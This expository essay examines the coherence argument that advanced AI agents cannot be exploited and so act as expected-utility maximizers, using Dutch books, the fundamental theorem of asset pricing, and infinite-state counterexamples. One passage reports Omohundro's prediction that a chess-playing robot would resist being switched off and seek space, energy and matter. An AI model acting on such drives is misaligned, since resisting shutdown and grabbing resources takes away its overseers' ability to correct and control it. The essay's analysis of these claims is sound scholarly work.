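# What infinite-dimensional no-arbitrage theory implies for claims that coherent agents cannot be exploited

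## Bets, prices and the claim that advanced agents cannot be exploited

In both probability theory and mathematical finance, a list of prices fails a basic test if somebody could trade against it and be certain of a profit. When there are finitely many possible outcomes and finitely many bets, prices pass the test exactly when some probability distribution over the outcomes makes each bet's price equal its average payoff. Philosophers use this result to argue that a person's degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability, and economists use a version of it to price options and other securities. Since about 2007, some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence have used related arguments to predict that nobody will be able to exploit a sufficiently advanced AI agent. They conclude that such an agent will act on probabilities and on a consistent scale of value.

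The shared result fails in its simple form when there are infinitely many outcomes, bets or trading dates, and finance theorists had to add stronger conditions to recover it. An AI agent may well face such cases. How much of the prediction still holds in them depends on what "exploit" means, and the usual definition starts with bets.

### States, gambles and prices

A football match ends in a home win, a draw or an away win. Each of these is a *state*, one complete way for the uncertain matter to turn out. A *gamble* is a payoff that depends on the state, such as a ticket that pays 1 after a draw and nothing otherwise. An agent's *price* for a gamble is the amount at which it will both buy and sell. Bruno de Finetti, the Italian mathematician who based a theory of probability on such prices, called them "previsions". The *exploiter* is whoever trades with the agent at these prices to profit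 at no risk, or at a controlled risk.

Suppose that the agent's prices for the three tickets are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3, and that an exploiter sells it one of each.

| Result | Agent pays | Agent receives | Agent's net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home win | 1.10 | 1.00 | −0.10 |
| Draw | 1.10 | 1.00 | −0.10 |
| Away win | 1.10 | 1.00 | −0.10 |

The exploiter needs no opinion about football. Every ticket is fair by the agent's own lights, and the loss shows up only when someone adds the three together. Had the prices been 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2, the exploiter would have bought the tickets instead, paying 0.90 for a certain 1. Both trades are *Dutch books*: finite sets of bets, each acceptable to the agent, that together cost it at least some fixed positive amount in every state. (The words "fixed positive amount" do no work with three states. With infinitely many, a loss can be real in every state and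 still shrink towards zero along the list.)

Finance is usually concerned with a weaker form of exploitation called *arbitrage*, a trade that costs nothing, never loses, and gains in at least one state that counts as possible. Suppose the prices are 0.5, 0.5 and 0. They sum to 1 and allow no Dutch book, but an exploiter can take the away-win ticket for free, and it pays 1 if the away side wins. If everyone agrees that an away win is impossible, the ticket is worthless and there is no arbitrage.

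The set-up assumes that the agent will buy or sell a bet at the same price, whereas real bookmakers buy low and sell high. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2017) has an imaginary reader raise this objection. He grants that quoting a single price is bad practice, because a better-informed customer will choose whichever side suits him. He treats the Dutch book as shorthand for a longer story in which the agent merely prefers more apples to fewer. The set-up also assumes that an agent willing to take each bet alone will take them all together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* describes a man with four dollars who needs two for the bus. He might take either of two 2-dollar bets, but not both, since losing both means walking home. The common reply is to count payoffs in units of what the agent values rather than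 in money, which assumes that those units add up across bets.

### From bad prices to bad preferences

A Dutch book exploits an agent's prices for uncertain events. Similar trades can exploit preferences that involve no uncertainty. In Yudkowsky's example, a diner prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. He starts with a mushroom slice, pays a penny to swap it for pineapple, then swaps the pineapple for onion and the onion for mushroom, so he ends up with the same kind of slice and one penny less. Economists call this a money pump. Yudkowsky calls the diner's conduct a "dominated strategy" because keeping the first slice would have been strictly better.

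His second case looks more like the football tickets. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then sells one orange for 2 apples and another for 3. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, three apples fewer than she started with. She bought oranges at 4 apples each and sold them at 2 and 3, so no single rate of exchange fits her trades.

Expected utility is a recipe for avoiding both kinds of mistake at once. The philosopher Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, introduces it through a bet on a fair coin that wins £10 on heads and loses £4 on tails. Its expected value in money is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 = £3. Expected utility keeps the weighted average and replaces the money with utilities, numbers that measure how much the agent wants each outcome, and the coin's chances with the agent's own probabilities. For an act *a*, with states *s*:

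EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s*) × U(outcome of *a* in *s*).

An agent maximizes expected utility if it always picks an act for which this sum is highest. Doubling every utility, or adding a million to each, doesn't change the agent's choices, so the scale is arbitrary.

People often break the rule. In a version of an experiment named after the economist Maurice Allais, most subjects prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, yet prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. If the utility of nothing is zero, the first preference requires U($1m) > 0.9 × U($5m). The second requires 0.45 × U($5m) > 0.5 × U($1m), and doubling both sides gives 0.9 × U($5m) > U($1m), which contradicts the first.

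Yudkowsky builds a trade against this pattern. A switch has two settings: A gives $1 million for certain, and B gives a 90% chance of $5 million. The switch starts at A, and someone will toss a coin. If it lands heads, the subject gets nothing, and if it lands tails, he gets whatever the switch selects. Before the toss, A gives him a 50% chance of $1 million and B a 45% chance of $5 million, so he pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, he then faces a choice between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, and he pays another penny to move the switch back to A. If he had left the switch alone, he would have been a penny better off after heads and two pennies better off after tails.

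### The argument about advanced agents

The step from such examples to a forecast about machines goes back to *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*, by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007). He predicted that systems able to improve themselves will converge on an architecture that comes from John von Neumann's work on the foundations of microeconomics. In a March 2008 talk in Memphis, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), he argued that an agent is open to exploitation unless it behaves as if it maximized expected utility, with probabilities that it updates by Bayes' rule (the standard rule for revising a probability on new evidence). By exploitation he meant a loss of resources that brings no compensating benefit by the agent's own values. This can happen without an adversary. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis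 can waste time and energy driving in circles.

Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. An agent that is open to exploitation stands to lose something it values and to get nothing it values in return.
2. A sufficiently capable agent will not leave itself open to such losses.
3. Every agent whose choices do not fit the maximization of expected utility, for some probabilities and some utility function, is open to exploitation.
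4. So the choices of a sufficiently capable agent fit the maximization of expected utility.

Step 1 is close to a definition, and steps 2 and 3 make the substantive claims. To support the claim that capable agents remove their exploitable weaknesses, Omohundro compares three pressures. Markets and natural selection act against a weakness only while a competitor is exploiting it. A machine that inspects and rewrites its own design, he argues, will consider "all possible vulnerabilities", including those nobody has found yet, and will remove them where that does not take too many resources. Bales, who sets out the argument in order to criticize it, offers a simpler reason on its behalf. Developers will work hard to make their systems competent, and a system that others can drain of resources is less competent. The mathematician Lionel Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, appeals to competition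 over time, which may favour agents that a utility function describes well even if nobody designed them that way.

Yudkowsky's version is more guarded, because perfect consistency usually takes too much computation. An advanced machine may be inconsistent in ways too subtle for people to notice, in which case they still have to treat it as consistent.

Proponents of the claim that only expected utility maximizers are safe from exploitation cite several theorems in support. Omohundro credits von Neumann and later economists with an "expected utility theorem". Yudkowsky speaks of a large family of "coherence theorems" that all point to the same structure. He describes his own demonstrations as intuitive arguments that such a theorem ought to exist, not as proofs. As far as he understands it, the real argument is the complete class theorem of the statistician Abraham Wald.

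Bales makes the claim precise by breaking it into four. A standard theorem guarantees that an agent acts as if it maximized expected utility when its preferences satisfy four axioms:

- *Completeness*: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- *Transitivity*: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C. The diner's preferences break this.
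- *Independence*: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a given chance of A to the same chance of B when the rest of the chance leads to the same third thing. The Allais preferences break this.
- *Continuity*: if it ranks A above B and B above C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, and will keep B when the chance of C is high enough.

The argument then needs a trade against violators of each axiom, and philosophers dispute whether completeness has one.

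### What proponents infer about such agents

If the argument works, it describes how an agent behaves. According to Bales, an agent that "maximizes expected utility" might store a utility function and probabilities and compute with them, or it might only act as if it did. He considers the second, weaker reading enough for prediction.

Yudkowsky also argues for the weaker reading, using the example of Robert, a hospital administrator who wants to save as many lives as he can on a fixed budget. Leaving aside options too large for the budget, Robert must act as if he put one price on a life, because otherwise he could save more people by moving money between programmes. Yet he may find such a price repugnant and never think of a number. If he accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 a life, rejects every option above $600,000, and meets nothing in between, then any price between the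 two describes his choices equally well. Yudkowsky therefore treats probabilities and utilities as the obvious default description of an advanced machine, at least approximately and barring special cases.

Omohundro also argues that a system that expects to modify itself has to make its present goals clear to its future versions, so he expects it to write down its utility function explicitly and guard it against change. He derives the "drives" of his title from this. For example, a robot built only to play chess would resist being switched off, because it can't win games while off, and it would try to acquire space, energy and matter, because these help with almost any goal.

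Later work on whether AI agents will seek power often starts from the same description. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) assumes that the agent maximizes expected utility, and calls this the standard assumption in the field. In a footnote, he mentions the justification that optimization will weed out agents prone to sure losses, but says he is sceptical of it.

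### Two meanings of "coherent"

The word "coherent" has two senses in much of this literature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, de Finetti called degrees of belief coherent if no Dutch book can be made against them. In that sense, the word applies only to an agent's prices for gambles. Writers on AI often use it much more broadly. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* treats an agent as coherent if it has a utility function that its behaviour serves, and Yudkowsky applies the word to preferences, trades and beliefs alike.

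An agent can be coherent in one sense but not the other. Suppose the pizza diner prices the football tickets at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Nobody can make a Dutch book against those prices, so he is coherent in de Finetti's sense, but he will still pay a penny to get his own slice back. From here on, "coherent" has de Finetti's sense, and "expected utility maximizer" refers to an agent that is coherent in the other sense.

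### Adding up finitely and infinitely many probabilities

The laws of probability have a weaker and a stronger version, which differ only when there are infinitely many events. Under *finite additivity*, the weaker version, the probability that one of finitely many mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities. For example, if a home win has probability 0.5 and a draw has probability 0.3, the probability that the home side does not lose is 0.8.

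*Countable additivity* extends this to an endless sequence of exclusive events. If a fair coin is tossed until it lands heads, the first head comes on toss 2 with probability 1/4, on toss 4 with probability 1/16, on toss 6 with probability 1/64, and so on. The probability that it comes on an even-numbered toss is then the sum of the series, 1/3.

A probability can satisfy the finite rule and break the countable one. Imagine a lottery that draws one positive whole number, and an agent that considers every number equally likely. The agent cannot give them all the same positive probability, because enough of them would add up to more than 1. So each number gets probability zero, and the zeros sum to zero, although some number is certain to be drawn. De Finetti and the statistician Leonard Savage thought such opinions permissible, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that both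 declined to make countable additivity a requirement on rational belief. Standard probability theory and most of mathematical finance assume countable additivity.

### Betting problems without a last item

With three states, a gamble is a list of three payoffs, or a point in three-dimensional space. A betting problem is infinite-dimensional when no finite list is enough. There may be infinitely many states, as when a payoff depends on how many days a machine runs before it fails and that number has no upper limit. There may be infinitely many assets or bets, such as a separate ticket for every finite pattern of future coin tosses. Or there may be infinitely many trading dates, either because trading never ends or because the agent can trade at any instant during an afternoon. The three often occur together. For example, if a coin is tossed every day forever, there are infinitely many dates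 and infinitely many possible histories.

An agent with an open-ended future can run into any of them. If nobody has fixed the date on which it stops, it has no last decision from which to reason backwards, and it cannot list in advance every bet that others will propose. Levine describes a worked-out theoretical example called logical induction, a method by which a reasoner with limited computing power can hold degrees of belief about mathematical statements. Each day it sets prices for statements of arithmetic, as if each were a share on a stock exchange, while a slow process of proof reveals which of them are theorems. Because there are infinitely many statements and days, unexploitability here means that no trader that computes reasonably fast and risks only a bounded amount can make unbounded profits.

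Most statements of the argument about AI cover only finite cases. Levine states the expected utility theorem for a finite set of outcomes, Tarsney works with finite decision trees, and Bales considers only finite sequences of decisions, a restriction he considers appropriate for modelling advanced AI. Arbital's page *Coherence theorems* notes that extending the results to continuous spaces often makes the standard proofs much more complicated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a practical reason to consider only finitely many bets: nobody can place and settle infinitely many, so a loss that requires all of them is purely theoretical. Omohundro's forecast is harder to restrict to finite cases, because his self-improving machine looks for weaknesses that no competitor has yet exploited, and he sets no limit on the number of bets or dates it considers.

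## The finite theorem: no arbitrage means prices come from a probability

With finitely many states and finitely many gambles, the connection between unexploitable prices and probabilities is exact. Suppose that an agent quotes prices π₁, …, πₙ for *n* gambles, and that gamble *k* pays f_k(s) in state *s*. Anyone who buys one unit of gamble *k* from the agent gains f_k(s) − π_k. The exploiter may hold any quantity h_k of each gamble (a negative quantity means selling to the agent), and gains add up across gambles. Then exactly one of the following is true:

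- The exploiter has an arbitrage: for some quantities, the total gain Σ h_k (f_k(s) − π_k) is at least zero in every state and above zero in at least one.
- Some probability Q gives every state a positive weight and makes every price the expected payoff: π_k = Σ Q(s) f_k(s), summing over states, for every *k*.

Finance theorists call this the fundamental theorem of asset pricing, a name that *The Mathematics of Arbitrage* (Delbaen and Schachermayer, 2006) credits to Philip Dybvig and Stephen Ross. Since every state here counts as possible, Q is an equivalent pricing measure. The statement ignores interest. To include it, one divides all prices and payoffs by the value of the bank account and applies the theorem to the results.

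The two cases exclude each other. Under Q, every gamble has an expected gain of zero, and so does every combination of gambles. An arbitrage would have a positive expected gain, because it never loses and it gains in a state that has positive weight. Showing that Q exists whenever there is no arbitrage is harder, and the geometry is easier to follow with an example.

### A share with three possible payoffs

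A share costs 1 today and will pay 0, 1 or 2, depending on which of three states occurs. Cash keeps its value. The probabilities q₁, q₂ and q₃ must sum to 1, and the share's expected payoff must equal its price, so q₂ + 2q₃ = 1. Subtracting one equation from the other gives q₁ = q₃. Every solution therefore has the form (t, 1 − 2t, t), and all three numbers are positive exactly when 0 < t < 1/2.

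Now the agent must price a new claim that pays 1 in the third state and nothing otherwise. Its expected payoff is *t*, so any price strictly between 0 and 0.50 is free of arbitrage. If the agent offers 0.60 for the claim, the exploiter sells the agent one, buys half a share for 0.50 and keeps 0.10.

| State | Kept at the start | Half a share pays | Owed on the claim | Exploiter's net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
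| First | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Second | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Third | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The exploiter makes at least 0.10 in every state, so this is a Dutch book as well as an arbitrage. At a price of 0.50, the same trade nets 0, 0.50 and 0, which is an arbitrage but not a Dutch book. Taking the claim at a price of zero is also an arbitrage but not a Dutch book.

De Finetti's coherence therefore allows the end points 0 and 0.50, which the absence of arbitrage rules out. Maggis (2023), in *The birth of (a robust) Arbitrage Theory in de Finetti's early contributions*, proves the general rule. If an agent already has coherent prices for some gambles, its price for a new gamble preserves coherence exactly when it lies in a certain closed interval. The upper end is the lowest cost of a portfolio that always pays at least as much as the new gamble, here 0.50 for half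 a share. The lower end is the highest cost of a portfolio that never pays more than the new gamble, here 0 for an empty portfolio. If the agent chooses a price of 0.30, for example, only the probability (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) fits, and that determines the price of every other payoff on the three states.

The pricing probability Q can differ from everyone's forecast. In an example from Delbaen and Schachermayer, a share costs 1 today and will be worth either 2 or 1/2 tomorrow, with equal chances. An option pays 1 if the share rises and nothing if it falls, so its expected payoff is 1/2. But anyone can reproduce the option by borrowing 1/3 and buying 2/3 of a share, which costs 1/3 of their own money. The only price that rules out arbitrage is therefore 1/3. This means Q gives a rise a probability of 1/3, even though everyone in the example agrees that the chance is 1/2.

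### Why the probability exists

In the three-state example, before the new claim is added, one share bought at a price of 1 gains −1, 0 or 1, which is the point (−1, 0, 1) in three-dimensional space. Other quantities give multiples of this point, so the set V of achievable gains is a straight line through the origin. With more gambles, V is a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent through the origin, because the exploiter can scale trades up and down and combine them. An arbitrage is a point of V, other than the origin, with no negative coordinates.

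Albanese (2026), in *Constructive Probability*, gives the classical proof, which separates V from a second set, K. This consists of all points whose coordinates are at least zero and sum to 1. With three states, K is the triangle with corners (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The proof runs as follows:

1. If there is no arbitrage, V and K have no point in common. Some pair of points, *k* in K and *v* in V, is then as close together as any such pair can be, at a distance d > 0.
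2. Let q = k − v. Since *v* is the point of V nearest to *k*, the arrow *q* is perpendicular to V, so Σ q(s)g(s) = 0 for every achievable gain *g*.
3. Since *k* is the point of K nearest to *v*, no point of K lies less far along the direction of *q* than *k* does. So Σ q(s)x(s) ≥ Σ q(s)k(s) = d² for every *x* in K.
4. Each corner of K has a 1 in one state and zeros elsewhere. Putting the corners in for *x* gives q(s) ≥ d² > 0 for every state.
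5. Dividing *q* by the sum of its coordinates turns it into a probability Q. Every achievable gain has expectation zero under Q, including f_k − π_k, so each price equals the expected payoff.

In the example, the origin and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) are a nearest pair, which gives equal probabilities and *t* = 1/3. Any other *t* strictly between 0 and 1/2 prices the share just as well.

Mathematicians call the underlying fact Stiemke's lemma, and its proof depends on the choice of K. If we separated V only from the points whose coordinates are all positive, (0, 1, 0) would also work, since it is perpendicular to the line, but it gives the first and third states no weight. That weaker separation proves the corresponding theorem for Dutch books, which says that an agent's prices allow no Dutch book exactly when some probability, which may be zero for some states, makes each price the expected payoff.

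Step 1 of the proof relies on finite dimension. Two sets can fail to meet and still have no gap between them. For example, the region above the curve y = 1/x for x > 0 never touches the horizontal axis but comes arbitrarily close to it. Step 1 rules this out because K is closed and bounded, and therefore compact in finite dimensions, and because V is closed, meaning that any limit of achievable gains is also achievable. Every linear subspace of a finite-dimensional space is closed. In an infinite-dimensional space V may not be, because a sequence of trades that each use finitely many bets may approach a payoff that would require infinitely many. K is also no longer compact, and with infinitely many states an agent can have coherent prices and still lose money in every state.

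Albanese also gives a proof that avoids compactness by using an algorithm that always stops. For each state in turn, the algorithm looks for nonnegative weights that are at least 1 on that state and minimize the sum of the squares of the gambles' weighted gains. If this sum reaches zero for every state, adding up the weights and rescaling them gives Q. If the minimum is above zero for some state, the exploiter gets an arbitrage by holding each gamble in proportion to its remaining weighted gain. For the claim at 0.60, starting from the third state, the remaining weighted gains are about 0.088 for the share and −0.147 for the claim. The exploiter therefore buys 0.6 of a share for each claim it sells, and nets 0, 0.60 and 0.20.

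In the finite case, a calculation can settle whether an agent's prices are exploitable, and it produces either a probability or a trade that anyone can check. The calculation may be long, since Albanese's bound for *m* states is *m* × 2^*m* rounds for each starting state, or about 21 million for 20 states.

### From de Finetti to Harrison and Pliska

De Finetti published his version in 1931. He imagined a bookmaker who must accept any bet on a list of events, in either direction, at the prices he has set. As Maggis reconstructs the theorem, the bookmaker is coherent exactly when his prices form a finitely additive probability. Suppose A and B cannot both happen and he prices "A or B" above the sum of his prices for A and B. An exploiter can sell him the bet on "A or B", buy the separate bets on A and B from him, and keep the difference whatever happens. If he prices "A or B" below that sum,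 the exploiter reverses the bets.

Maggis says few people in mathematical finance know the essay mainly because it was in Italian and argued more in prose than in formulas. He quotes the decision theorist Robert Nau, who wrote that the asset pricing theorem of the 1970s is "just de Finetti's fundamental theorem of subjective probability, with discounting thrown in". This is nearly right, except that de Finetti's condition is weaker than the absence of arbitrage, as Maggis stresses. It excludes only sure losses of at least some fixed amount, so the weights it yields may be zero. Albanese blurs this difference by calling the absence of arbitrage "coherence" and crediting that condition to de Finetti.

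The logicians Abner Shimony and John Kemeny published the stronger condition in 1955. A discussion note, *On Falling Short of Strict Coherence* (1968), quotes Shimony's definition: a bettor's rates are at fault if, for some set of stakes, he "can at best lose nothing" and would lose in at least one possible case. For whoever takes the other side of those bets, this is an arbitrage. Neither man was thinking of markets. In *Fair bets and inductive probabilities*, Kemeny complained that earlier work on how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis had laid down the axioms of probability without justifying them, and he hoped fair betting would justify them. Schachermayer (2010), in *The Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing*, credits them with the theorem for finitely many states.

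Finance theorists reached this theorem through option pricing. In 1973 Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert Merton worked out option prices by assuming that no arbitrage exists, and their prices matched those given by a much older method, which takes expected values under a suitably altered probability. According to Schachermayer, Stephen Ross was the first to study systematically why the two methods agree. Ross separated the trades that cost nothing or less from the payoffs that are positive in every state, so even with finitely many states he could not guarantee that every state would have a positive weight.

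Harrison and Pliska (1981), in *Martingales and stochastic integrals in the theory of continuous trading*, supplied the extra step and allowed for several trading dates. A trader can then change his holdings at each date based on what has happened so far. Following two such strategies at once is itself a strategy, so the total gains still form a set like V and the same proof works. At any date, the price of each asset equals its expected price under Q at the next date, given what has happened so far. Otherwise, buying or selling the asset in that situation and reversing the trade one date later would have a nonzero expected gain under Q. Probabilists call a price with this property a martingale, which is why Q is usually called an "equivalent martingale measure" in finance.

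### A missing link in the argument about agents?

Long before anyone applied arbitrage to AI, Nau and McCardle (1991) argued in *Arbitrage Rationality Equilibrium* that the absence of arbitrage would be a more secure foundation for decision theory, game theory and the theory of markets than the usual axioms about preferences. John Wentworth, who writes on AI alignment, later applied the asset pricing theorem to the argument about advanced agents and presented it as the missing link of the Dutch book arguments.

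The gap Wentworth has in mind is between two familiar arguments. Money pumps such as the pizza diner's suggest that an agent's preferences among outcomes that are certain should fit a utility function. Dutch books suggest that if the agent deals with uncertainty by taking a weighted sum of utilities, the weights should be probabilities. Neither explains why the agent should take a weighted sum at all. Wentworth grants that more advanced theorems do explain it, in particular the complete class theorem on which Yudkowsky relies, but he thinks most readers find them hard to follow. The asset pricing theorem looks like a simpler way to fill the gap, since it shows that an agent either leaves an arbitrage open or values assets by a weighted sum over outcomes.

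Wentworth's informal proof counts equations and unknowns. With N assets and M outcomes, an arbitrage consists of N quantities that must meet M + 1 conditions, one for the payoff in each outcome and one for the cost. A set of weights consists of M numbers that must meet N conditions, one for each price. A system of equations usually has a solution when it has at least as many unknowns as equations. So we expect an arbitrage if there are more assets than outcomes, and weights otherwise. Wentworth acknowledges that this ignores special cases, and that the weights might be negative or not sum to 1. He rules out such weights with the ordinary Dutch book arguments.

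Counting assets and outcomes can give the wrong answer on small examples. If the price of the three-state share rises from 1 to 3, there are still two assets, cash and the share, and three outcomes, so one would expect weights to exist and arbitrage to be impossible. The weights (0, −1, 2) do sum to 1 and value the share at 3. But the share never pays more than 2, so an exploiter can sell it to the agent at 3 and keep at least 1. The count fails because an arbitrage only has to satisfy inequalities. A gain of 1, 2 or 3 in some state will do equally well, so holdings of just a few assets can satisfy any number of such conditions.

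The ordinary Dutch book arguments don't rule out the weight of −1 either. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents them, they start from the agent's betting quotients for particular events and combine bets at those rates into a sure loss. Here the agent has quoted no rate for the second state, and no combination of cash and shares pays off in that state alone, so nobody can place the bet that would exploit a negative weight. A negative weight also doesn't always mean that there is an arbitrage. When the share costs 1, there is none, yet the weights (0.6, −0.2, 0.6) are among those that fit the prices.

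The count is also misleading when there are more assets than outcomes. Cash and the three football tickets make four assets on three outcomes, so one would expect an arbitrage. Most prices picked at random would allow one, but ticket prices of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 do not. Wentworth mentions that prices may happen to line up in this way and says that linear algebra takes care of such cases, but they are the main case for an argument about agents that nobody can exploit.

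Convex separation fixes all of these problems. If there is no arbitrage, it gives weights that are positive and sum to 1, however many assets there are, without a separate Dutch book argument. So the theorem Wentworth wanted is true for finitely many states and assets, even though his proof fails.

The theorem may not close his gap. A consistent ranking of outcomes that are certain determines only their order. If utilities of 0, 1 and 2 describe an agent's ranking of three outcomes, so do 0, 1 and 4. But an even chance of the best and the worst averages 1 on the first scale, which makes it as good as the middle outcome, and 2 on the second, which makes it better. A weighted sum makes sense only on a scale where differences have a definite size. The asset pricing theorem assumes such a scale, because it requires payoffs that the exploiter can add, multiply and trade in any quantity at an unchanged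 price. Money roughly meets this requirement when the stakes are small, but a ranking alone does not. The theorem therefore applies to an agent that already trades at fixed prices in some such unit, and it gives no reason why every capable agent should have one.

Wentworth's method of proof doesn't extend to the infinite case. With infinitely many assets and outcomes, there are infinitely many unknowns and equations, so comparing their numbers proves nothing. The separation argument at least shows that we should check whether a sequence of trades can approach an arbitrage that no single trade achieves.

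## Infinitely many states: coherent prices that lose money in every state

De Finetti's test always detects an agent that loses money in every state if there are finitely many states, because one of the losses must be the smallest. With infinitely many states there may be no smallest loss, so the test can miss such an agent.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2006), in *The Fundamental Theorems of Prevision and Asset Pricing*, give an example with infinitely many states, numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, which might be the number of days a machine runs before it fails. A gamble pays 1/n in state n, and the agent prices it at 0. The exploiter can take the gamble for nothing, so the agent loses money in every state, paying 1 in state 1, 0.50 in state 2 and 0.01 in state 100.

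The price is still coherent, because a Dutch book requires the agent to be sure of losing at least some fixed positive amount, and the agent's loss in state n falls below any such amount once n is large enough. Raising the stakes doesn't change this. If the exploiter takes a million units, the agent still loses only a millionth in state one trillion. If there were only N states, the agent would be sure to lose at least 1/N, and the same trade would be a Dutch book.

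This agent fits the first step of the argument about advanced agents because it is certain to lose something it values and get nothing in return. A developer who tested it only for Dutch books would find nothing wrong.

### Three grades of arbitrage

Maggis distinguishes three grades of arbitrage, using names from *Pointwise Arbitrage Pricing Theory in Discrete Time* (Burzoni, Frittelli and colleagues, 2016). The last grade depends on a *reference measure*, a probability assumed in a market model that determines which events count as impossible.

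| Grade | Exploiter's gain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uniformly strong arbitrage | Above some fixed positive amount in every state | Football tickets at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.3 |
| Strong arbitrage | Above zero in every state | The 1/n gamble at 0 |
| Arbitrage under a reference measure | Certain not to be negative, and above zero with positive probability | Football tickets at 0.5, 0.5 and 0, if an away win has positive probability |

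Every trade in one row also meets the definitions in the rows below it. A uniformly strong arbitrage is the same thing as a Dutch book, so coherence excludes it but permits the other two grades.

The free away-win ticket is not an arbitrage if an away win counts as impossible. But Schervish and colleagues point out that the price of the 1/n gamble allows arbitrage whichever states count as impossible. The exploiter gains in every state, and the states cannot all be impossible.

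The first two grades always coincide when there are finitely many states, and they can also coincide when there are infinitely many. Burzoni and colleagues prove that they do in a market where payoffs depend continuously on asset prices and one option's payoff grows faster than all the others. That option confines the problem to a closed and bounded range of asset prices, where a continuous payoff that is always positive has a lowest value above zero. The payoffs of the 1/n gamble have no lowest value, so the two grades differ for that gamble.

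### De Finetti's theorem for infinitely many states

Since the agent's price for the 1/n gamble is coherent, de Finetti's theorem should supply a probability that fits it. Maggis states the theorem for any collection of bounded gambles, finite or infinite, where "bounded" means that a gamble's payoffs all lie between two fixed numbers. The agent's prices are coherent exactly when some finitely additive probability p makes every price the expected payoff:

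π(f) = E_p[f] for every gamble f on the list.

The proof of one direction is the same as in the finite theorem. If p exists, every finite combination of bets has an expected gain of zero, so none is a Dutch book.

The proof of the other direction constructs p from the prices. Coherence fixes the price of every finite combination of the priced gambles. If the exploiter could assemble the same payoff in two ways at different costs, he would buy the cheaper version, sell the more expensive one and keep the difference in every state. The prices must then be extended to every bounded gamble. A single new gamble always has at least one coherent price, because its coherent prices form a nonempty closed interval. To add infinitely many gambles, Schervish and colleagues use the Hahn–Banach theorem, which guarantees that a consistent extension exists but gives no formula for it.

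Let p(A) be the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the event A happens. De Finetti's original theorem for events shows that p is a finitely additive probability. These ticket prices also determine the prices of all other gambles. If we round a gamble's payoffs down to whole cents, the rounded gamble takes only finitely many values, so it is a finite bundle of tickets. Its payoff is within a cent of the original payoff in every state, so by coherence its price is also within a cent of the original price.

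Suppose a ticket pays 1 if the state is at most m and nothing otherwise. Countable additivity would require its price to approach 1 as m grows, because in any given state the ticket pays 1 once m is large enough. Coherence does not require this, because for every m there are still states in which the ticket pays nothing, so its payoff is never within a cent of 1 in all states at once.

In the example, a ticket on state n never pays more than n units of the 1/n gamble. Those units cost nothing, so the ticket's coherent price is 0. Every finite set of states therefore has probability zero, as in the lottery over all whole numbers.

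This cannot happen with finitely many states, where every linear pricing rule is a list of weights, one for each state. With infinitely many states there are other linear rules, such as pricing a gamble at the limit of its payoffs as n grows, whenever that limit exists. This rule prices the 1/n gamble at 0, a ticket on any single state at 0, and a certain payment of 1 at 1. No list of weights can do this, because the weights would all have to be zero and still sum to 1.

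Maggis proves that coherent prices open to a strong arbitrage never fit a countably additive probability, because such a probability gives a positive expectation to any payoff that is positive in every state. The events "the payoff is above 1/m" grow to cover all the states as m increases, so at least one of them must have positive probability. His example uses the numbers above 0 and up to 1 as states, and a gamble that pays the number itself and is priced at 0. The p that fits this price gives probability 1 to the interval between 0 and 0.01, to the interval between 0 and 0.0001, and so on, although no number belongs to all of these intervals.

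The converse fails, so an agent can be safe from strong arbitrage and still have prices that fit no countably additive probability. Suppose we add a state 0 to the list. One gamble pays 0 in state 0 and 1/n in each other state n, and another pays 1 in state 0 and −1 in every other state. The agent prices both at 0.

- To gain in state 0, the exploiter must hold some quantity b of the second gamble, and this loses b in every other state. Holding *a* units of the first gamble brings in only a/n, which is less than b when n is large. So there is no strong arbitrage.
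- Under a countably additive probability, the first price requires state 0 to have probability 1. The second gamble would then be worth 1, not 0.

Burzoni and colleagues describe how, in general, everyone may agree that no ordinary probability fits the prices yet disagree about which trade exploits them. In this example, someone who rules out state 0 would take the first gamble, and someone sure of state 0 would take the second.

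### Splitting off the part that belongs to no state

A finitely additive probability does fit both of these prices. It puts half its weight on state 0 and spreads the other half so far along the list that every finite set of the remaining states gets none. It is a mixture of two kinds of probability, and every finitely additive probability has a unique decomposition of the same form:

p = α p_c + (1 − α) p_f, with α between 0 and 1.

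Here p_c is countably additive and p_f is *purely* finitely additive, meaning it has no countably additive part. When the states form a list 1, 2, 3, …, a purely finitely additive probability assigns zero to each state.

Suppose an agent's probability for state n is half of 2^(−n). These probabilities sum to 1/2, and the other half of the agent's probability is purely finitely additive. If a gamble's payoffs approach a limit, the agent prices it at half its expected value under the weights 2^(−n), plus half the limit. The gamble that pays 1/n in state n has an expected value of about 0.69 under those weights and a limit of 0, so the agent prices it at about 0.35.

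The purely finitely additive part can give a large probability to an event that is almost impossible under the reference measure. *Finitely additive probabilities and the Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing* (Kardaras, 2009) explains that, for any positive number, however small, all of this part's mass lies on some event whose reference probability is below that number. For example, if the reference measure gives state n the weight 2^(−n), the probability that n is above 20 is about one in a million, but the agent just described assigns it a probability slightly above one half.

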